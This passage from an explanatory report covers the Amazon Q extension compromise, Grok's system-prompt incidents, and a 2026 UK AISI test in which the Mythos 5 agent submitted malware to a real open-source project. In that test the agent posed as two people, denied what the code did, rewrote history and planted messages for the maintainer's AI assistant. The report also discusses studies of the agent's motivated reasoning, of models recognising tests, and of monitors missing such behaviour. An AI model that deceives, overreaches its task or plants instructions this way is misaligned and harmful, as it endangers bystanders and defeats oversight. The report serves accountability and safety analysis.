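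On 17 July, AWS released version 1.84.0, which included what the downloader had fetched. The next day, someone opened a pull request to remove the downloader. The pull request had three reviewers, which Bargury found was unusual for the project. AWS released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after 1.84.0.

### How the attacker got in

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first public report, includes the hacker's claim to have simply submitted a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Some commentators took this to mean that Amazon had reviewed the malicious code and let it through. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon's AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025), an opinion column, states that Amazon approved the request without spotting the commands.

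AWS gave a different cause. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), its build service held a GitHub token with more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to commit code directly, and the release process then included that code automatically. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) described how an attacker could get such a token:

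1. The attacker submits a pull request.
2. AWS CodeBuild, the build service, automatically builds the proposed code.
3. That code reads the repository's token from the build machine's memory.
4. If the token allows writing, the attacker can commit whatever they like.

The hacker's story and AWS's mostly fit together, since someone who got a powerful token through a pull request might well feel it had been handed over on a silver platter. The stories differ only on whether anybody at Amazon approved the malicious code, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. Bargury searched an archive of GitHub activity for the account lkmanka58 and found nothing by it in the repository in June. This does not refute the hacker's story, because the pull request could have come from another account.

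The pull request used to take the token is still missing from the public record. The Stack, a technology news site, explained that an attacker can add malicious code to a pull request, wait for the automatic build, and then overwrite the branch's history to erase the code. It also reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other activity by the attacker. Bargury asked AWS to publish the missing requests and say what else it had asked GitHub to delete.

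If AWS is right, no one approved the malicious change. Responsibility then rests with whoever gave the token write access and let strangers' code run where the token was available. Similarly, LiteLLM's over-broad owner token did more harm than any reviewer. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that branch protection, mandatory signed commits or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. Branch protection seems the most direct remedy, provided the build service's token could not override it.

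AWS advised customers either to avoid automatically building pull requests from strangers or to use filters that let only trusted users' requests start a build. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) disclosed that such filters were faulty in four of its own repositories. The filters accepted any account number that contained a trusted one, so an outsider with such a number could start a build and gain administrative permissions. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found the fault, and AWS said nobody else had used it. AWS then checked all its other open-source repositories.

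### What Amazon told users, and when

AWS removed the code before it told the public that anything was wrong. 404 Media published its story on the morning of 23 July, California time, and AWS issued its bulletin that evening, nearly five days after releasing the repaired version. According to SC Media, AWS first wrote that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification". By 25 July, AWS had revised the bulletin to state plainly that it had distributed malicious code and to tell users to remove every copy of version 1.84.0.

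vLLM also shipped its repair first, but AWS explained only after a journalist had, and its spokespeople wouldn't say on the record why. A former AWS manager quoted in The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* thought the silence was arguably worse than the malicious code. The hacker told 404 Media that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a test of whether Amazon would own up.

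AWS said the code failed to run because of a syntax error, and that no customer environments changed. Corey Quinn, an AWS expert quoted by The Stack, objected that Amazon could not know this. Under the prompt, the agent would log its deletions in a file on the victim's own machine, where Amazon couldn't see it. The objection would be strong if AWS had relied on an absence of complaints, but AWS says it inspected the code, and every copy would contain the same error. The Stack wrote that the attack failed, but also that the faulty prompt "could be seen executing" on customers' machines, so AWS's account may be too simple.

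### Grok in May: an unauthorised change

Grok answers questions on the social network X, where anyone can tag it in a conversation. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies.

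xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, so in principle it treated prompts like code. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), xAI said that someone had circumvented that process but did not say who. It promised three things, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change
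- to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- to set up a team, working around the clock, to catch bad answers that automated systems missed

The second promise came late, since xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. In a since-deleted post preserved by Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The post appears to be about the February episode. If so, xAI had about three months' warning that one person could change the prompt without approval.

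### Grok in July: the lines nobody had published

On 8 July, when its prompts were already on GitHub, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze its account on X that evening. Willison looked through the published prompt for a cause. His best guess was an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if Grok could support them, along with another to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

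xAI's explanation, four days later, blamed different lines. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported, xAI had updated some code "upstream" of the bot on the night of 7 July. The update brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to the broadcaster KEYT. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI said it had identified these lines through ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It concluded that they had led Grok to echo hateful posts in a conversation instead of refusing to join in.

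Willison checked the history of the published prompts and found that the line about offending people had never been there. Anyone who reviewed every published change, as xAI invited the public to do, would have missed it.

xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Musk's own explanation, in a post quoted by CBS News, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two overlap, since an instruction to match a user's tone makes a bot more compliant. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could be the whole story, because similar edits don't push other companies' models into racism. Willison replied that even if the prompt had set it off, the episode pointed to a looser approach to safety at xAI. The ablations are decent evidence that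 the lines triggered the behaviour in Grok. They are no evidence that a better-trained model would have behaved the same way.

xAI described the July change as an update that "was implemented", with no mention of anyone breaking the rules. So either the checks it had promised in May did not cover that part of the code, or the update passed them.

### An outsider and an insider

| | Amazon Q | Grok, May | Grok, July |
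|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | An outsider with a stolen token | An unnamed employee, according to xAI | xAI, in a software update |
| Where | A public repository | An internal system | An internal system |
| What outsiders could inspect | The malicious commits and their removal | xAI's statement | Published prompts that lacked the blamed line |
| Individual publicly identified | No, only an account name | No | No |
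| Who answered for it | AWS | xAI | xAI |

The attacker got in because anyone could submit code to the open Amazon Q repository. That openness also let Bargury publish a minute-by-minute timeline the day after the story broke. Nobody outside xAI could do the same for Grok, because xAI holds the records of who edited the prompt and who approved the July update, and is also the company that has to explain those changes.

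xAI probably knows who made the May change, while AWS may never learn who lkmanka58 is. For users this matters less than it seems. An employee's name would not tell them whether the next employee could do the same thing. A description of how the change got past review would help more, and AWS eventually gave one for its own failure. xAI said that its process had been "circumvented" and left it there.

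### What publishing the prompts achieved

Babuschkin argued for openness, saying users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, adds that outside experts can hardly verify a company's safety claims or replicate results without the prompts.

Publishing Grok's instructions did help outsiders check a fix a week after the July episode. The new Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and xAI announced a fix. Willison (2025) found the commit in the public repository and quoted the added sentence, which told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. He also saw xAI tighten a related instruction afterwards. Without the repository, the public would have had only xAI's word that it had changed anything.

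But nothing shows that the published prompt is the one in use. A build attestation can narrow the similar gap that the xz attack exploited, but a chatbot's users never receive a file they could check. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard said that xAI's repository did not match the live system. Willison thought that xAI updated the repository by hand whenever somebody remembered, and recommended automatic updates. Those would prevent forgotten updates, but might have missed the July lines, which entered through other code.

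Users can also try to get a chatbot to recite its prompt. Willison argues that the results are usually accurate, because different people using different tricks recover the same text. This gives outsiders a rough check on what a company publishes, but only after a prompt has gone live. Some of Grok's prompts became public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing instructions for several characters, including one told to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world.

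### The repository in 2026

xAI has not kept the published prompts current. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, gives the repository's last update as December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project's activity, likewise put the last commit six months back and rated the project inactive. xAI may have resumed since June, and an old date doesn't prove that the live prompts had changed. It is hard to believe, though, that xAI left them all alone for half a year, after changing them several times in one week of July 2025.

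In March 2026, during that gap, X began an urgent investigation into new racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Outsiders trying to find out whether a prompt change had caused the posts had only the December text to read.

Although xAI has neglected its repository, only it and Anthropic, of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, publish the system prompts of deployed models. Anthropic also logs changes to its prompts, but the published versions cover only its website and mobile apps, not the service that other developers build on, and they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to include the system prompt in a report on each model. xAI has signed the chapter that contains this commitment, but a prompt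 in such a report won't necessarily become public.

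## The test agent that submitted malicious code to a real project

In July 2026 an AI agent sent malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented a second person to vouch for the code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running the agent in a hacking exercise that had nothing to do with the project. Nobody had told the agent to attack the project, whereas in the Amazon Q and Grok cases somebody gave an AI system bad instructions.

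### The test and its results

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exercise compared a new range with an existing one by running seven models a total of 122 times. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but had open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, to measure the most the models could do.

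The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents' instructions set no limits on what they could do on the internet. The instructions told the agents to keep going and "try different methods and tools", in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds the number of Mythos 5 runs involved:

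| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 17 by 43 and 2 by 35 would not give comparable rates, because AISI split connected behaviour into separate actions. One Mythos 5 run apparently accounts for seven of the 17. Counting runs with at least one such action instead gives 21% and 3%. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that gap if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also had the wrong instructions, and AISI's summary doesn't give the number for each model.

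AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), allows a fairer comparison because it put eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, although in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models recognised far more often that AISI was testing their alignment, so they may be less safe in real use than their low scores suggest.

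### The pull request and its invented supporter

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the open internet for a way into the range. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it found a developer whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. The agent concluded that infecting the developer's project, myNetwork, would give it control of a machine in the range. Neither the developer nor the project was connected to the exercise.

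The agent used the account name miraholt31 to open a pull request containing code that would install malware. AISI's diagram of the attack, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the change presented as a fix for a crash. The agent also emailed two maintainers under invented names and left instructions meant for the developer's AI coding assistant. A fake bot message, addressed to whichever AI agent read it next, reported that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged.

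Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code to look harmless and, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), rewrote the Git history, which contributors can do on their own branches. Anyone who arrived later would have seen harmless-looking code and a malware warning from someone they didn't know.

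The agent, posting as miraholt31, also denied that the code downloaded or ran anything, kept asking the maintainer to merge it, and at one point claimed that the bad code was left over from private testing. It then used a second account, lbrandt-dev, to pose as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The diagram Willison reproduces includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second post "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Afterwards miraholt31 thanked lbrandt-dev for "the independent verification".

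The second account lacked write permission, so it could only persuade, and it partly succeeded. Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the replies from both accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. Agreement between the two accounts was stronger evidence than one account's word only if separate people were behind them, and Demir had no way to check that. He settled the matter by running the code in his own sandbox to see what it did, with Claude's help in evaluating it.

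Fake supporters also helped Jia Tan, but they did so over several months, while this whole attempt lasted about 34 hours. A rule requiring contributors to disclose AI help would have made little difference, because the agent was posing as two humans.

### Who stopped it

In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer who "caught and refused to approve the malicious code", and separately mentions that a member of the public opened suspicious code in an isolated environment. SC Media, citing Reuters, gives Demir the main role. The two accounts are compatible, because Demir found the malware and raised the alarm, and the maintainer confirmed the finding and closed the pull request. AISI's technical report includes Demir's warning, under the label PERSON_C, but someone who read only the shorter summary could easily think the maintainer noticed the problem unaided.

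The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped the agent by ending every run within an hour of the alert. By then, GitHub had suspended an agent's account for hosting malicious repositories, and the agent had appealed.

### Who answers for the agent

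Nobody approved or shipped this change, so the remaining questions are who wrote it and who must put things right. Mythos 5 wrote the code, Anthropic built Mythos 5, and AISI ran it. None of this was visible on GitHub. Signing the commits would not have revealed it, because the account names could not be traced to a real person and agents shared accounts, so one name could stand for several agents.

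Outsiders can trace the attack to AISI because AISI kept the transcripts, recognised its own agent in them, and told the people affected. A less scrupulous operator could have deleted the logs, and the attacker would have remained anonymous to Demir. AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agent left behind, which protects users but leaves AISI's own account as most of the public record.

There is a strong case for holding the operator, AISI, responsible. AISI chose the task, deliberately gave the agent internet access and switched off the filters. By contrast, in three other incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under AISI's conditions attacked real targets. One of Schneier's readers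 complained that talk of "runaway AI" helps companies avoid accountability.

AISI accepted much of this. It wrote that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree" and that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable as intended. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its summary does not discuss legal liability, which The Record reports is one of the questions such incidents have raised.

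The developer is also partly responsible, since most of the models AISI tested stayed within scope under the same permissive conditions. In its first statement, Anthropic called for a wider conversation about how to test capable agents safely, which put the emphasis on the testing (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had changed its tone and called the model's behaviour severe (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

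In August AISI planned an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In late October AISI was still sharing the transcripts, so METR had no findings to report yet. This review is separate from two other pieces of METR work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate incidents, but it covers only those from Anthropic's own testing.

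### Did the agent know the people were real?

AISI gave two main reasons for caution about what the incident proves. One is that some tasks were misconfigured. Agents on the harder range sometimes received the instructions for the easier one and wrongly concluded that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This explains at most part of the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with the correct instructions.

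AISI also could not tell whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, because its reasoning contained evidence for both readings. Schneier, who read the published prompt, thought the models had broken no rules and merely found loopholes, like a genie granting a badly worded wish.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing the agent's summary of its own work. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its working history with such a summary. They took the one from just before the malicious pull request, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 then resumed the task from the edited summary in a simulator with no internet connection, 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

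Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16 additions. But when the investigators stopped to ask, it needed only about four additions to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. This counts against the loophole theory, because the model could identify the limit when asked.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file with instructions for Claude as a sign of a planted target, but many programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never target a real outsider, so the maintainer must be simulated. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Every clearly invalid reason the investigators found supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect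 that training rewarded finishing the task, but they couldn't confirm this without access to Anthropic's training data.

Although these results come from simulations and rely heavily on what the model wrote about itself, they are a reason to be cautious about using an agent's recorded reasoning as provenance. A transcript can show what the agent did, but the agent's stated reasons may be excuses. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an automated monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

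When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 other changes, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. AISI had given no such instruction in July because it was not clear then that models with alignment training needed one. The instruction would probably have helped a great deal, but an operator could not have relied on it alone.

### How narrow was the margin?

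AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier. Its caveats don't weaken this conclusion much, because they concern how often an agent would try such an attack, not what was there to stop it.

In the myNetwork case, very little stood in the way of the attack. Demir was a bystander with no duty to look at the code, and he wavered. AISI's diagram shows that the agent briefly had access to the sandbox in which a suspicious outsider, apparently Demir, tested some of its code. If he had opened the code on his everyday computer, he could have become the first victim. But few people seem to have downloaded myNetwork's releases, so a successful attack might have reached only a handful of users. Small projects are also the least likely to have a second reviewer.

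AISI stresses that the public cannot buy these models in the configuration it tested. That is true, but somewhat less reassuring for Mythos 5. iTnews reports that Anthropic supplies it to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety filters built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, although an agent had already pressured a maintainer in a milder real-world case. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's pull request. The agent then published a personal attack on him to get the decision reversed. It hid no malware in its code and didn't use a second identity to complain, so the maintainer knew what he had rejected and who was attacking him.

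## The Linux kernel's rule for AI-assisted patches, and the alternatives

No project can make an attacker like miraholt31 admit to being an AI agent, so rules about AI mostly affect people willing to follow them. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, adopted a rule about AI in early 2026. Contributors may use AI to write patches (proposed changes, which kernel developers send by email), but a human must take responsibility for each one. The project also asked contributors to label AI-assisted patches, but dropped the label within the year. Some other projects ban AI-written code.

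### What a Signed-off-by line certifies

The rule builds on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the kernel has used since 2004. At the time, the company SCO was suing IBM over code in Linux, and the developers wanted a record of how each piece of code had entered the kernel. Contributors accept the certificate by adding a Signed-off-by line with their name and email address. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the line typically appears in the same email or commit message as the code.

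Many other projects have adopted the certificate. The copy used by an email program, OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, gives the contributor three options, and at least one must be true:

- I created this, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It is based on earlier work which, to the best of my knowledge, has an open-source licence that lets me submit it.
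- Someone who certified one of these things gave it to me directly, and I haven't changed it.

Contributors also agree that the project may keep the sign-off indefinitely, as the Embedded Linux Wiki shows. The last option in the list lets a maintainer pass on other people's work, so a patch can collect several sign-offs on its way into the kernel. A patch from July 2026 carried these lines (without the email addresses):

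```
Signed-off-by: Christian Brauner (Amutable)
Reviewed-by: Lorenzo Stoakes (ARM)
Reviewed-by: Jeff Layton
Reviewed-by: Jori Koolstra
Signed-off-by: Jonathan Corbet
```

Brauner wrote the patch and Corbet passed it on, and each certified that he had the right to do so. The three people listed between them vouched for its content.

People who sign the certificate don't certify that the code works, that it is safe, or that they have read it. Karl could truthfully sign off his timeout fix. So could Jia Tan have signed off the dot that disabled the xz sandbox, since it was presumably not copied from anyone. Kernel maintainers ask signers to use a known identity and refuse anonymous contributions, but the sign-off is a line of plain text and nobody checks identity documents.

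AI-written code doesn't fit the certificate well. A person who typed one sentence into a chatbot may not have created the result even "in part", and can't know what the model copied. Kernel maintainers discussed this at their annual summit in December 2025, which LWN covered in *Leading items* (2025). Greg Kroah-Hartman thought the existing sign-off process should cover the legal issues. Steve Rostedt agreed that the submitter is responsible, but worried that a court might rule years later that some model violates copyright, leaving the kernel with a large clean-up. Ted Ts'o replied that developers could always have submitted code that their employers hadn't cleared, and that this had almost never come up.

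### The rule in Linux 7.0

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, merged the new policy on 10 February 2026, according to the policy file's history log. It shipped with Linux 7.0. The text, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, addresses AI tools as well as the people using them. It has three main requirements:

- AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the DCO.
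- The human submitter reviews all the AI-generated code, checks the licensing, adds a personal sign-off and takes full responsibility for the contribution.
- The patch should carry an Assisted-by line that names the AI tool and the model version.

The second requirement goes well beyond the certificate, because the sign-off on an AI-assisted patch now implies that a person has reviewed the code, which a sign-off on a handwritten patch never did. The line looks the same in both cases, so someone reading the Git history can't tell whether it implies a review.

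A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers any tool that creates a meaningful part of a patch, including older ones that don't use AI. It exempts spelling corrections, autocompletion and mechanical renaming. Under the guidelines, contributors should say which tools they used, on which parts, and how they tested the result, and should include the prompts if a few of them produced most of the code. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit, and if they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

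Under these guidelines, individual maintainers may treat an AI-assisted patch like any other, ask for extra testing, give it lower priority or refuse it outright. Sasha Levin, who drafted the policy, had reported some consensus at the summit that patches made without human involvement were unwelcome. Under the published guidelines, which are milder, people who generate contributions automatically should expect more scrutiny.

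A newer version of *AI Coding Assistants* adds a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test. It "must never send anything itself". A person therefore has to decide to submit each patch, although nothing can show that this person did more than send it.

### How the label came and went

The argument over labels goes back to June 2025, when Levin described in a talk how an LLM had generated one of his kernel patches. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was among those surprised. The following month Gilbert, in *[RFC PATCH] docs* proposed disclosing such tools in a line of the commit message. One respondent objected that developers had long used programs to format code and write tests without saying so. A tool's name also gives little indication of how someone used it, and the respondent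 suggested putting a fuller explanation in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

At the December summit, Torvalds said a tag wasn't necessary. He wanted the community to encourage disclosure and experiment with its form, without hard rules. Ts'o pointed out that some people may want to lie. Dan Williams answered that a rule would at least show that the community values transparency. Levin added that the tools follow the documentation. He said he would add a request for disclosure there but wouldn't try to enforce it.

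Torvalds expressed the same doubt about honesty a few weeks later. Lorenzo Stoakes had objected to treating LLMs as just another tool, given the risk of a flood of careless AI-written patches. Torvalds (2026) replied on the mailing list that "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such" and that the documentation "is for good actors". He was talking about careless contributors, but hostile ones have even more reason not to disclose their use of AI.

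The rule still became stricter on 30 March, when Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, added it to the main guide for submitting patches. Under the revised guide, contributors "need to" acknowledge their use of advanced coding tools, and failing to do so might impede acceptance of their patches.

By July several developers wanted to shorten the label or remove it. Corbet (2026) circulated Brauner's patch for comment in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Brauner argued in the patch that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no useful information. The resulting text kept the tag but reduced the AI part to three letters. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the LLM had done instead of which LLM was used.

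| Version | Example | What the commit reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` | The AI tool, the model and two conventional code checkers |
| Brauner's version, July 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` | That some LLM helped |
| Ryabitsev's suggestion | `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | What the LLM helped with |
| Published text by November 2026 | None | Nothing, unless the contributor volunteers it |

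Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement. In his patch, quoted by Pinchart (2026), he added two objections to the one about advertising: not everyone followed the rule, and nobody had explained what the information was for. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags before applying patches. A missing tag on those patches wouldn't show that the contributor had failed to disclose.

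Enforcement was the hardest problem. One developer in the same debate pointed out that contributors can deny using an LLM because there is no definite proof, so the rule penalises people who are open about it. The reply was that hiding it is also risky, because kernel development runs largely on trust and a contributor whom maintainers catch deceiving them can expect a harder time with later patches. That risk deters people who hope to contribute for years, but it does little to deter someone who created an account last week.

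In October Levin, who had written the original rule, proposed deleting it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports Levin's finding that only about 10% of recent commits carried the tag, though developers were thought to use AI far more widely. Kroah-Hartman, who had supported the tag, now supported removing it. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) described the matter as decided, but Linuxiac noted a day later that nobody had merged the change yet. It has presumably been merged since, because by early November the published policy no longer had an attribution section.

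The companion guidelines still ask contributors to disclose their tools, as Pinchart had pointed out in July. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers agreed that they still want to know how a patch came about, and the suggestion was to put this in the cover letter. That helps the reviewer, who reads the letter before deciding, but it is less useful to an investigator two years later because Git doesn't normally store cover letters. The investigator would have to find the original email in the mailing list's archive and could no longer search the code's history for a standard label.

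LPAR, a personal blog, complains that nobody will now be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a defect. The complaint has some merit, and Rostedt's worry about a court ruling partly answers Layton's question about what the information is for. With the Linux 7.0 tag, kernel developers could have listed the patches that a particular model helped write if it turned out to raise copyright problems or repeat a mistake. Brauner's shorter tag would already have made that impossible. But a list built from the original tag would have missed most of the affected patches, and probably the most carelessly written ones in particular.

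### The case for a ban

In April 2024, the Linux distribution Gentoo banned contributions made with AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A month later, the NetBSD operating system project said it would presume AI-generated code to be "tainted". Its developers may not commit such code without written approval from the project's core team.

Posch writes, without citing a source, that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but there are prominent counterexamples. LWN's December 2025 edition listed the password managers Bitwarden and KeePassXC among the projects accepting AI-generated work, and described Fedora and the kernel as accepting it or leaning that way.

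Copyright is the best argument for the bans, because the damage is hard to undo. If a court ruled against a model's output, a project that had accepted it for five years would need to find every affected line and rewrite any code since built on it. LPAR also warns that a project can't enforce its licence on machine-generated text, because US law gives such text no copyright. It concludes that companies could make Linux proprietary once nobody can tell which parts came from AI. This seems too strong, since people wrote most of the kernel, and the official guidance LPAR quotes lets authors claim the portions they wrote themselves. But they need to know which portions those are, and a ban would spare them from tracking this if contributors obeyed it.

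A ban also saves maintainers time. A volunteer may need an evening to establish that a plausible patch is wrong, even if someone generated it in minutes. Under a ban, the volunteer can close an obviously generated patch without reading it or giving a technical reason.

A ban on AI-assisted patches gives contributors who would have labelled their work a reason to hide how they wrote it, so the project still receives some of that code but loses the information about its origin. This is a worse problem than the usual objection, which is that nobody can enforce a ban because honest people obey it and the rest conceal what they did. The Developer Certificate of Origin is about as hard to enforce, and projects still find it useful because anyone who signs it dishonestly puts a false statement on the record.

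Torvalds objects to judging code by the tool used to write it. When Laurent Pinchart argued in October for clear expectations about AI use, Torvalds answered sarcastically that the kernel might as well forbid compilers and make developers prove themselves in assembly code. The comparison doesn't answer the copyright argument, since nobody has made the same legal complaint about compilers, but it works better for safety. Developers weakened PyTorch's loading protection in several projects by adding `weights_only=False`, which anyone can type by hand, and a ban on AI wouldn't have made reviewers check those lines more carefully.

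### Explaining the code, or knowing the contributor

LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, has had a policy since early 2026 that takes a middle course. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review its output before asking anyone else to review it, and they remain fully accountable as the authors. Mesa, which provides graphics drivers for Linux, expects contributors to understand what they submit and be able to justify it, as do the kernel's guidelines.

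This approach is attractive because a maintainer doesn't have to detect AI. If Ines had asked Karl why the tests no longer hung, he would have had to tell her that he had turned off the confirmation step, or lie. A contributor who can't answer such a question fails the check, whether the code came from a model or a web page.

*Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a forum discussion at Modular, the company behind the Mojo programming language, shows how easily people can believe they understand a change. Contributors argue over a pull request, written with AI, that added a function for capitalising text. The function handled only the basic English alphabet, although Mojo supports text in every script. The pull request's author hadn't known about a similar problem that another contributor, mzaks, had reported in 2023. The author estimated that the work took five minutes with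 AI and would have taken an hour by hand, and that the maintainers would have rejected it either way. But mzaks disagreed that the handwritten version would have been rejected too, because anyone writing it would have started by looking at the neighbouring functions and seen at once how complicated the subject was.

Written explanations are also becoming easier to fake. miraholt31 answered every objection to its pull request so fluently that Demir doubted what he had found. A contributor who doesn't understand a patch can paste the maintainer's question into the model that wrote the patch and send back a competent answer. The test is still worthwhile when the maintainer knows the contributor or can talk to them in person, but this is rare in most open-source projects.

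Some people would therefore rather limit who may contribute. A limit protects the review capacity that Chiang considers scarce, and nobody has to guess whether a stranger is human or used AI. One participant at Modular suggested a fairly gentle version, in which maintainers mark issues as approved for work so that newcomers know what is wanted before they write anything. The same person noted that maintainers hate to hurt people's feelings, so they spend time writing a kind refusal for every unsuitable pull request.

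Limits can do harm that a project won't see, such as turning away someone who would have become a good maintainer. They would also have done little to stop someone as patient as Jia Tan. Projects need strangers for more than code. Demir had no role in myNetwork when he warned its maintainer about the malware, so a project that restricts pull requests would be wise to leave its comments open.

### The rules of AI frameworks

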